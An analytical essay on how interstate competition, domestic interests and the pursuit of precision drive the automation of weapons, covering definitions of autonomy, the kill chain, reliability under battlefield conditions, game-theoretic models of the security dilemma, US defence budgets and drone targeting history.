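# How military competition drives the automation of weapons, and why reliability is hardest where automation is most wanted

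## What is being automated, and the argument in outline

Military automation is the use of machines for tasks in war that people used to perform. The machines can be simple or sophisticated. A naval mine that explodes when a ship passes does a job that once needed a gun crew, and software that sorts satellite photographs does one that once needed a room of analysts. Armed forces have been automating tasks for well over a century, often to save labour or to keep their own people out of danger.

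In the 2020s, machines have come much closer to choosing whom and what to attack. Drones, most of which still have human pilots, account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. On September 30, 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new military command for autonomous and robotic systems. About seven weeks later, the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva to consider rules for weapons that select their own targets. After more than a decade of talks, they agreed to continue for another two years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

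A common explanation for the trend is competition, in which each state automates because a rival might do so first. Testing that explanation requires careful wording, because people use "automated", "autonomous" and "AI" for overlapping but different things.

### Automation, autonomy and data

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon uses almost the same words in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Campaigners for a treaty use a similar definition. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing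 and attacking targets, not on technical sophistication. The service adds that international forums have no agreed definition.

A data-driven system's outputs depend on patterns learned from, or searched for in, large stores of collected data. Early military decision software ran on decision trees and rules that specialists wrote by hand. Developers now more often train a model to extract patterns from many examples. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift in its survey of military systems.

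Three weapons show that a weapon can have some of these properties without the others. The first is a heat-seeking missile. A pilot points it at an enemy aircraft, waits until the sensor in its nose detects the engine's heat, and fires. The missile then steers itself towards the heat. The steering is automated, but the pilot chose the aircraft. In its classic form, the missile also follows a fixed rule that engineers built in, rather than one learned from data. Even so, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics complain the American definition is broad enough to include heat-seeking missiles and naval mines. The complaint has some merit, because a missile that loses its aircraft and turns towards another source of heat attacks something that nobody selected.

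A crew on the ground flies a remotely piloted drone over a radio or satellite link, watches the video and decides when to fire. Software may hold the aircraft level and keep the camera on a moving car, but this automation does not make the weapon autonomous. Software can also help select the people such a drone strikes. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, an Israeli system known mainly from journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts. It combines calling patterns, message records, social media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person and ranks people as possible targets. If a drone crew strikes someone from such a list, the crew still fires the weapon, but software has already done much of the target selection.

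The third weapon is a drone that picks its own target with learned image recognition. Its developers train a model on many labelled pictures of tanks, trucks and other objects until it sorts new pictures acceptably well, and in flight the drone attacks whatever the model classes as a target. This weapon is automated, autonomous and data-driven. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, may be an example. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition (a drone that searches an area for a target and destroys itself in the attack), and it can reportedly find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

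A weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, searches for enemy radars by their transmissions and dives on them. It needs only a simple tracking function to do this, and no operator picks the individual radar.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually describe human control of a weapon by the person's place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person has selected or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the machine can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Automatic ship defences against incoming missiles can work this way. With a human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets without supervision.

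The vocabulary fits official policy only roughly. Just Security matches "in the loop" to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. But the Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, even though a supervisor can stop them. The policy's 2012 version did not require a human in the loop, although many people believed it did. The phrase never appears in that version, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

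It can even be unclear whether a human is in the loop or out of it. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is hard to say whether a person or the machines selected those targets.

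The human's role also depends as much on orders as on engineering. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission, as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. A change of settings or orders could take that decision away from the operator without a new aircraft. For the same reason, outsiders often cannot tell which mode a force used. A 2021 UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to any operator, but the manufacturer disputes that the weapon was autonomous.

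### The kill chain and the OODA loop

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. It is sometimes shortened to "find, fix, finish", but a fuller American version has six steps. A force finds a possible target, fixes its identity and location, tracks it as it moves, and targets it, which means deciding whether to strike and with what. The force then engages, or attacks, the target and assesses the damage to decide whether to strike again.

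Automation has advanced furthest at the start of this chain and in the last seconds of the attack. Ukraine's battle-management software, Delta, combines feeds from drones, commercial satellites and acoustic detectors with sightings that civilians report through chatbots. CSIS's July 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* calls automatic target recognition and navigation assistance routine in Ukraine. Once an operator has selected a target, some munitions can keep pursuing it on the final approach even if the radio link fails.

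In the middle of the chain, machines mostly make recommendations. Lavender ranks people, and its companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Israel maintains that a human operator approves every lethal or destructive action. Wood and colleagues list assessment after the strike among the tasks that AI may take over in fully autonomous aircraft, most of which are still in development.

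A good deal of human labour remains. According to CSIS, a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through video goggles, typically takes three to six people: pilots, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. It is unclear whether any force has automated the whole chain in one weapon. CSIS first writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The safer reading is that Russia has used weapons capable of full autonomy, and that outsiders do not know how often the machine selected the target itself.

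The kill chain describes what one side does to one target, while the OODA loop, a model from the American colonel John Boyd, describes a contest between two sides. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself by fitting the new information to what it already knows, decides what to do, and acts. Its action changes the situation, so both sides must observe again. A side that completes the cycle faster gains an advantage because its opponent is responding to a situation that has already changed.

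Wood and colleagues place decision-support software in the first three phases, where it sifts raw intelligence during observation, assembles scattered data into a picture during orientation, and generates and ranks options for the decision. Autonomous weapons extend automation to the fourth phase, action. Only relative speed matters in this model, so a staff that halves its decision time gains no advantage if the enemy does the same, but it falls behind if only the enemy speeds up.

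### Reliable under which conditions?

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users intend under stated conditions of use. A claim that a weapon is "95 percent reliable" has no definite meaning unless someone specifies where, in what weather and against whom it is used.

A recognition system can be much less reliable in battle than in testing because the conditions differ. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system identifies vehicles correctly 98 percent of the time in clear view and 60 percent of the time through smoke or camouflage. Its overall reliability is the success rate in each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs. On a test range where nine vehicles in ten are in clear view, that gives 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 94 percent. In a battle where only two in ten are in clear view, it gives 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.60, or about 68 percent, even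 though the machine is the same and the testers made no mistake. An enemy who learns of the weakness will also make more smoke, which lowers reliability further.

For data-driven systems, the second success rate may also be unknown. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and they warn that performance can collapse over differences a person would consider irrelevant. The quantity of training data is little reassurance, because a count of images doesn't indicate which terrain, weather and disguises they cover. The algorithm in South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile learned from more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues convert into less than ten hours of film. The conversion is a bit unfair, as they partly concede, because developers probably chose the stills with care and consecutive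 film frames are nearly identical.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, contains two standards that are in tension. One of its principles is that AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them. The directive also calls for confidence that weapons will work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Testers can meet the first standard on a range, but the second involves an opponent trying to push the system outside its defined uses.

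Reliability in this sense is also narrower than good judgment. During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders resolved to attack if Soviet forces shot down a reconnaissance plane, but changed their minds when one was shot down. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the episode to show that a machine could carry out its instructions perfectly and still do something its commanders no longer wanted.

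### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument that competition drives automation, and drives it too fast, runs as follows.

1. Military power is relative. A state's forces are strong or weak only by comparison with those of its rivals, so rivals watch one another and answer what they see.
2. Automation offers speed, precision and versatility, the last meaning the range of tasks and conditions that one system can handle without redesign.
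3. Domestic interests push the same way. Firms want contracts, armed services want budgets and missions, and legislators want spending in their districts.
4. Speed, precision and versatility are worth most where reliability is hardest to get, above all in contested environments, where an enemy can shoot at, jam or deceive the system.

The conclusion is that military competition pushes states to put weapons into service before the weapons are dependable.

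American doctrine already contains part of this reasoning. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved revised targeting principles that describe future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story syndicated by NDTV, the document cites the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI as reasons the armed forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

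Every premise is disputed. On relative power, Scharre doubted in 2019 that military AI resembled earlier arms races, in which states spent escalating sums on battleships or nuclear weapons, though he thought rivalry could still make everyone less safe. Sceptics about the benefits question how much of the promised speed and precision can be achieved outside demonstrations. On domestic interests, one objection is that services and firms also defend the crewed ships and aircraft that automation threatens. Some automated systems, such as defences that face a narrow range of threats, are both badly wanted and fairly dependable, which counts against the claim about reliability.

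The step from the premises to the conclusion is also disputable. A government that badly wants a weapon may still wait if it knows the weapon is unreliable. The conclusion follows only if governments come to fear being late more than they fear a weapon that fails, or if they cannot tell beforehand that it will fail.

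## Competition between states, and whether it is an arms race

Because military power is relative, two states can push each other into arming even when neither wants a war. A government that buys weapons to defend itself also gains the means to attack, and its neighbours cannot be sure which it intends. If they arm in response, the first government may end up no safer. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis defined it as a situation in which many of the things a state does for its own security make other states less secure.

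Charles Glaser pointed out that this is not obviously bad, since a rival that feels less secure may also be less inclined to attack. It is harmful if the rival responds and the exchange leaves both sides worse off than before. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on them. Gas added to the suffering of soldiers on both sides and gave neither side a significant advantage.

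Automation raises the same problem. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" and the machines turned out to make decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. His concern was defensive, and a Chinese official could reasonably have had the same worry about the United States.

### The dilemma as a two-state game

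Suppose two states, A and B, each choose once between holding back and automating, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives invented scores for how well each state does, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both automate, each scores 2 instead of 3, because they have spent money and taken on risk without gaining an advantage over each other. A state that automates alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 1.

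If B holds back, A scores 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A scores 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by automating, whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both automate and score 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have scored if both had held back.

At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma. He said they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the summit's non-binding principles, and the United States and China declined, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*.

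The result depends on how much a state gains by automating alone. Suppose a state that does so scores 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because its weapons are prone to accidents or its rival soon copies them. If B automates, A should still automate, because 2 beats 1. But if B holds back, A does better by holding back too, because 3 beats 2.5. Mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable, meaning neither state can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

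A's best choice now depends on *p*, its estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back gives A an average score of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Automating gives it 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is above two thirds. A government that thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival will hold back should still automate.

In the assurance game, neither state wants to attack or even to get ahead, and mutual restraint is the best outcome for both. They can still both automate, only because each doubts the other. The trust they need rises with the gain from automating alone and the loss from holding back alone. If the lone automator's score rises from 2.5 to 2.9, the threshold rises from 67 percent to about 91 percent. If that score stays at 2.5 but a state that holds back alone scores 0 instead of 1, the threshold is 80 percent.

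Which game is closer to reality depends partly on how much a state gains by automating its weapons first and alone. Work's question presupposes a large gain, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that in past military revolutions, getting a technology first mattered less than working out how to use it. If he is right, the gain is smaller, and the assurance game is the better model.

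Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI, rather than weapons, is the rational choice for each country. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, restraint is never the better choice for either player, so their claim can hold only if the payoffs are different or the game is repeated.

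Repetition can make restraint the better choice. Suppose the two states choose again every year, and each holds back until the other automates, then automates for good. With the original scores, a state that automates first scores 4 instead of 3 in that year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year. A government therefore has no reason to automate first if it values next year's points at least half as much as this year's.

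But this works only if each side can tell when the other has stopped cooperating. Satellite images can show how many ships and aircraft a state has, but not whether its drones wait for an operator's approval. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a state would struggle to find out, without fighting a war, whether its software for controlling drone swarms was better than a rival's.

The same difficulty limits how much diplomacy can raise *p*. In 2024 the United States and China made a non-binding pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, according to the US government, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should also stay in the loop on major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. A suspicious government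 should not change its estimate much because of a promise that nobody can check.

The model greatly simplifies competition between states. It includes only two governments, which choose whether to automate but not how much. It also assumes that both can choose restraint, which is hardly an option for Russia and Ukraine because they are already at war. The scores treat each state as a single decision-maker, with no firms or armed services inside it.

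### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Both critics and supporters of military AI talk about an "AI arms race". In a 2015 open letter, AI and robotics researchers warned that such a race would be virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief acquisition officer, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Scharre, who had led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in 2021 that no such race existed.

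He relied on Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race requires abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more states at the same time. The growth must come from their rivalry and not from domestic causes, and the states must have roughly comparable strength and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25 percent. The Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the US-Soviet nuclear race are the classic examples.

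Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and linked policies, but he thought they clearly failed the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had identified $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of the total of more than $700 billion. In later interviews he put the share at about 1 percent. He told the Carnegie Council that AI was "not even a priority", whatever defence leaders might say in speeches, and that inertia shapes the defence budget more than strategy does.

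The $5 billion figure is weaker evidence than Scharre suggests. Wallace's test concerns growth in total military spending, and one year's share does not show growth, since a tiny category can still double every year. The figure also covers only research and development, and Scharre concedes that nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships. Still, the figure makes it very unlikely that AI was driving the overall American military budget in 2020.

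Scharre also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon, and that most investment in it has nothing to do with war. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, makes the same point when he says that nobody talks about an electricity arms race. This is a good reason to avoid the phrase "AI arms race", but states could still race to build particular weapons that use AI. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships, even though the steam engines that powered them were also a general-purpose technology.

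In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre described the United States and China as being in an "adoption competition". He assumed that leading American AI laboratories might be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but estimated that the US military is at least five years, and perhaps ten, behind the frontier in using AI. A one-year lead in the laboratory therefore matters little, and the advantage will go to whichever military is better at buying the technology, experimenting with it and reorganising around it.

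Scharre advised governments in 2021 not to talk about an AI arms race, because a rival that believes in the race may cut corners to keep up. In the assurance game, such talk makes each side less confident that the other will hold back, and if their confidence falls far enough, both automate.

### What the 2027 budget changes

Scharre's figures predate the Trump administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which asked for $1.5 trillion for defence, 42 percent more than the current level (Edwards, 2026, *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*). The request includes nearly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office that oversees the development of drones and other uncrewed systems. The group received $225.9 million the year before.

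That comparison misleadingly suggests that spending on autonomy would rise more than two-hundredfold. In Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*, a Pentagon official says the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of all uncrewed efforts, including training and maintenance, so some of the money would pay for things that other parts of the Pentagon already do. The group could also take up to five years to spend it. A fairer comparison may be the request for all drone and counter-drone technology. Edwards puts that at more than $74 billion, three times the 2026 level, which is still an unusually large increase for one year.

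The group's $54 billion would be about 3.6 percent of the whole request. That share is not directly comparable with Scharre's 1 percent, because many uncrewed systems contain little AI and much military AI does not involve drones.

Congress may not provide the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the committee's spending bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. The same bill provides $14 billion for the F-35, a crewed fighter. The administration had sought the rest of its drone request mainly through reconciliation, a separate procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, so senators did not exactly reject it. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* puts the group's share of the reconciliation money at nearly 15 percent.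 Hegseth has said the administration will keep pushing for at least $350 billion through reconciliation whatever the result of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Says 2nd CCA Exercise With Air Combat Command’s EOU*.

Whether the United States meets Wallace's spending test could depend on that one measure. A real increase close to 42 percent would be far above his threshold. If Congress passed the request without the $350 billion, the increase would be roughly 9 percent before inflation, which is below it. Even the full increase would satisfy only part of the definition, because the money would also buy ships, munitions and missile defences, and because an arms race requires at least two states. Some researchers think that China spends about as much as the United States on military AI and autonomy, but its budgets for them are secret, so outsiders cannot check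 how fast they are growing.

### The Beijing parade and the Fury

The best-known recent example of the United States and China reacting to each other involves drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. In September 2025 China displayed several models of these drones at a military parade in Beijing. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times report by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, cites three unnamed US defence and intelligence officials who said the Pentagon concluded after the parade that its own programme was lagging behind China's. According to the report, American officials then pressed domestic firms to speed up.

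In March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, the American firm Anduril began producing the Fury, an uncrewed fighter that looks similar to the drones in the parade, at a new factory in Ohio. One defence official said this was part of an effort to close the gap with China.

The dates support a weaker version of this story. Anduril received its prototype award in 2024 and began ground tests in April 2025, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. General Atomics, which makes a competing aircraft for the same Air Force programme, first flew its design in August 2025. Both aircraft existed before the parade, so it cannot explain why the United States decided to develop them. At most, it explains why production began in March instead of June. The programme could still be a response to earlier Chinese work. At an air show in 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in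 unison and showed an animated film of them destroying a missile launcher.

Anduril also had commercial reasons to start early. The Air Force awarded its production contracts on June 17, 2026, about three months after the factory began work. A firm competing for an order has good reason to show the customer a working production line, whether or not there has been a parade in Beijing. The Air Force awarded the contracts four months ahead of schedule, and its chief of staff said the speed was needed to deter "any adversary", without naming China.

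The Air Force's plans do not seem to require production at full capacity. It wants more than 150 of these aircraft by the end of the decade, and about 1,000 eventually. *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports Anduril's claim that its line can already deliver up to 150 a year. If so, one factory could meet the target for the decade in about a year. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Fury had flown with F-35s, but the company was still working towards a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team.

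### What governments say about one another

Much of what the public knows about Chinese and Russian programmes comes from American officials. Two of them told Frenkel and colleagues that both countries are experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions on its own. They said China is developing systems that would allow dozens of drones to coordinate an attack without human input. Russia is building versions of its Lancet drone that can circle in the air and pick their own targets.

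These are claims by unnamed officials of a rival state, and readers cannot check the intelligence behind them. They may well be true, and the claim about the Lancet resembles what Ukrainian intelligence has said about another Russian drone, the V2U. But officials who want larger budgets have a reason to describe the threat as serious. The reporters also write that nobody can say clearly which country is ahead.

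Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, described China's policy differently. He told the reporters that China had proposed international frameworks for governing military AI and favoured a "prudent and responsible attitude" towards it, but he did not address the specific claims. Xi used more competitive language in 2024, when he called technology the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition.

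Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI would rule the world. The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026) reports that Russian planners set a goal in 2014 of making 30 percent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. But an uncrewed armoured vehicle that Russia tested in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed its targets. A foreign analyst who took the 2014 goal at face value would have badly overestimated what Russia could do by then.

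Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the serving and former Chinese officers he has talked to want to adopt AI but distrust it, and that they talk about keeping a human "above the loop" as a supervisor. He does not hear from them the more alarming argument, common in Washington, that an authoritarian government will automate more readily because it does not trust its own soldiers. Officers who speak to foreigners may be choosing their words. Scharre does worry that China's armed forces will take more risks with unproven systems because they feel behind the United States. American officials, meanwhile, believe that they are behind China in combat drones. Both beliefs can be sincere, and together they are enough to keep the security dilemma going.

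### Reaction or justification

When a minister defends a new drone by pointing to a rival state, the government may be buying it because of that rival. Or the air force may have wanted the drone anyway, and the rival made the request easier to defend. The minister would give the same speech in both cases, so the speech is weak evidence for either explanation.

A plan that changed would be much better evidence. For the Fury, it would help to have the production schedule from before September 2025, the revised schedule and a record of who changed it and why. The only public account of the motive comes from one unnamed official. Hegseth's January 2026 order that all the services speed up their adoption of AI could also explain haste in the same months.

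It also matters whether a purchase counters the rival's weapon. A state worried about Chinese drones might do better to buy air defences than to build similar drones. Building similar drones can be a sensible response, but an air force that already wanted them would probably do the same. Task & Purpose links the Pentagon's hurry over small drones to Ukrainian and Israeli attacks launched from behind enemy lines. An analyst it quotes also points to Iran's use of cheap drones to destroy expensive radars. In these cases the Pentagon is learning from other countries' wars rather than responding to a rival's build-up. US Southern Command plans to use the autonomous warfare group's resources against "narcoterrorism", a mission that does not involve a rival military power.

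The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the reason for its recommendations as a whole. The committee's bill adds about $4.1 billion for 25 extra F-35s, more than the $3 billion it gives the autonomous warfare group. Rivalry with those four countries may well explain why the bill's total is so large, but it cannot explain why the committee favored crewed fighters over drones.

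If governments are reacting to each other, their spending should also fall when a threat shrinks. A government that learned its rival's programme was smaller than it had feared would cut or delay its own, whereas one that mainly wanted the weapons for other reasons would find a new justification. The Shenzhen agreement could be a modest test of this. If both governments come to trust it, and fear was their main motive, their interest in weapons that need no operator should weaken. Rising spending on such weapons would be harder to interpret, because a government that cannot check its rival's promise still has reason to be afraid.

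## Precision and the demand for data: Beard, Zenko and automated targeting

The weapons a state already owns can create demand for new military technology, just as its rivals can. An air force with bombs that can hit a single building needs to know which building to hit. If it keeps drones overhead to find out, it then needs people or software to review the video. Much of the automation of targeting since the 1990s has come about this way.

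### Why accurate bombs needed better information

Jack Beard, a former Pentagon lawyer, traces the earlier steps in weapons automation in *Law and War in the Virtual Era* (2009). He writes about remotely controlled and partly automated machines, above all drones, not AI. He begins with competition between states, which know that others may settle a conflict by force and believe they have little room for error. He is therefore not surprised that the most industrialised countries have spent so heavily on military research since 1939.

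The US military wanted more accurate bombing because a bomb that destroys its target at the first attempt saves money, can break hardened targets, reduces the number of flights a mission needs, and lets the crew release it from a safer distance. Beard writes that humanitarian concern was not the main reason. Guided bombs became famous in the Gulf War of 1991, although more than 90 percent of the bombs in that war were unguided. By 2008 almost all the bombs on American aircraft were guided.

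More accurate bombs made information about targets more valuable. Suppose a bomb typically lands 100 metres from its aim point, and the target's reported position is typically wrong by 50 metres. If the two errors are independent, the bomb typically misses the target by √(100² + 50²), or about 112 metres. Halving the position error reduces the miss only to 103 metres, which is hardly worth paying for. If the air force buys guided bombs that land about 5 metres from the aim point, the typical miss falls to about 50 metres, and halving the position error cuts it to about 25. These invented figures show why an air force that has just bought guided bombs may want to spend more on surveillance next.

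After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon made "persistent surveillance" one of its goals. This meant watching many places, people and things continuously and in real time, so that enemies would have nowhere to hide. Satellites could not do this, because they pass over a given place only at intervals. Spy planes such as the U-2 could stay longer, but only for as long as a pilot could endure, and at some risk to the pilot. Drones removed both problems. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, could stay up for up to 36 hours and survey 40,000 square miles. By 2005 at least 41 countries were operating drones, and the US Congress had already written targets for unmanned aircraft and vehicles into law.

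Competition between states explains the beginning of this history better than the end. The United States adopted persistent surveillance most immediately to hunt al-Qaeda and the Taliban, neither of which was building drones that it had to match. By then each purchase was making the next one more useful. Beard supports his claim about competition with the work of international relations theorists, not with evidence about why the Pentagon made particular purchases. His history fits the weaker claim that rivalry can start a line of development which then continues without it.

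### More targets, and fewer excuses

The new technology was meant to let American forces attack more things. A drone such as the Reaper carries cameras, a laser for marking targets, and missiles, so it can find, follow and strike a target. Beard saw two patterns emerging. One was strikes to kill individual members of terrorist organisations, including at least 38 by Predator drones in northwest Pakistan between the end of August 2008 and March 2009. The other was a much fuller list of "strategic" targets, places whose loss would hurt an enemy government even if no soldiers were there.

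Precision can make the latter kind of attack more damaging to civilians. In 1991 American bombs hit Iraq's electrical grid accurately. Most of the country's water treatment plants then stopped working, which contributed to many civilian deaths from waterborne disease.

Beard's more original claim is that drones also unintentionally strengthened the law that protects civilians. Under the principle of proportionality, set out in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, even an attack on a legitimate target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take all "feasible" precautions. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of its main provisions as binding. Because "excessive" and "feasible" are vague, states had long been able to excuse attacks that killed many civilians. Beard argues that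 drones undermine the usual excuses, and he uses three earlier disasters to show how.

For much of its 1999 air campaign in the Kosovo war, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect them from Serbian air defences. On April 14 its pilots mistook tractors and other civilian vehicles for military ones and killed at least 70 refugees. A committee of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found nothing unlawful about flying at that height, though it thought the crews could have benefited from an early look from lower down. A drone can fly lower to inspect a target without endangering a pilot.

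Two days before the convoy attack, a NATO crew fired a missile at a railway bridge in Serbia just as a passenger train moved onto it. The crew then fired a second missile at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. The man guiding the missiles had a five-inch screen in a fast jet whose crew also had to watch for threats. A drone crew sits in an air-conditioned room with a larger picture and fewer tasks.

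The third disaster was the American bombing of the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad in February 1991, which killed about 300 civilians. American officials said their limited surveillance had not shown that families entered the bunker every night. A drone watching the entrance for several days could have shown this, and an attacker with such drones will find it harder to claim it did not know civilians were there.

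Drones also connect the crew to headquarters and its lawyers. On the first night of the Afghan war in 2001, a Predator drone appeared to have found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving Kabul. Lawyers at US Central Command reportedly raised several concerns, including the likely number of civilian deaths, and the strike did not go ahead. The video remains afterwards, so critics can ask to see what the attackers saw. Beard expected poorer countries to argue that states with extensive surveillance must meet a higher legal standard than states without it.

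He was probably right that drones weaken these excuses, but a state may not need an excuse. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, planners estimated how many civilians each strike would kill. If the estimate was 30 or more, the strike needed the approval of the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. About 40 or 50 targets met that threshold. Beard considers this an improvement because planners must face the expected deaths before they attack, but the procedure is also a way to approve such attacks. Restraint can also be temporary. NATO adopted very strict rules to avoid civilian deaths in Afghanistan, then greatly increased its air strikes when the Taliban regained strength in 2008.

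### Zenko on armed drones

Micah Zenko (2013), in *Reforming U.S. Drone Strike Policies*, examined how the United States used armed drones outside recognised battlefields, mainly in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. He wrote the report for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The US military's drone fleet had grown from 50 in September 2001 to 7,500 in April 2012, though only about 5 percent of those drones could carry weapons.

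A fully armed Predator or Reaper drone could stay in the air for more than 14 hours, compared with four hours or less for an F-16 fighter or an A-10 ground-attack aircraft. Not counting flights to and from the area, two drones could therefore watch one house for a whole day, which would take at least six jets.

A drone can also strike soon after its crew sees an opportunity. When the United States fired cruise missiles at Osama bin Laden in August 1998, planners had to predict where he would be in four to six hours. A man in a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could be 200 to 300 kilometres away by then. A missile from a drone overhead arrives within seconds, and in ten seconds the same car travels about 140 metres. The crew can divert the missile at the last moment if civilians come too close, and Zenko reports that crews have done so.

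His comparison is a little unfair to the cruise missile. The four to six hours included analysing the intelligence, getting the president's approval and programming the missiles, while the drone's few seconds cover only its missile's flight. A drone strike needs intelligence and approval too. The drone's real advantage is that officials can do this work while it watches the target, and can change their minds if the target moves. In kill-chain terms, persistence keeps the target fixed while a force decides whether to attack.

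American officials told Zenko that drones caused far less harm to bystanders than other weapons or special operations raids. The officials had been involved in the strikes, so their claim is hardly independent evidence, but they could give good reasons for it. Zenko accepted the claim and described conditions on which it depended.

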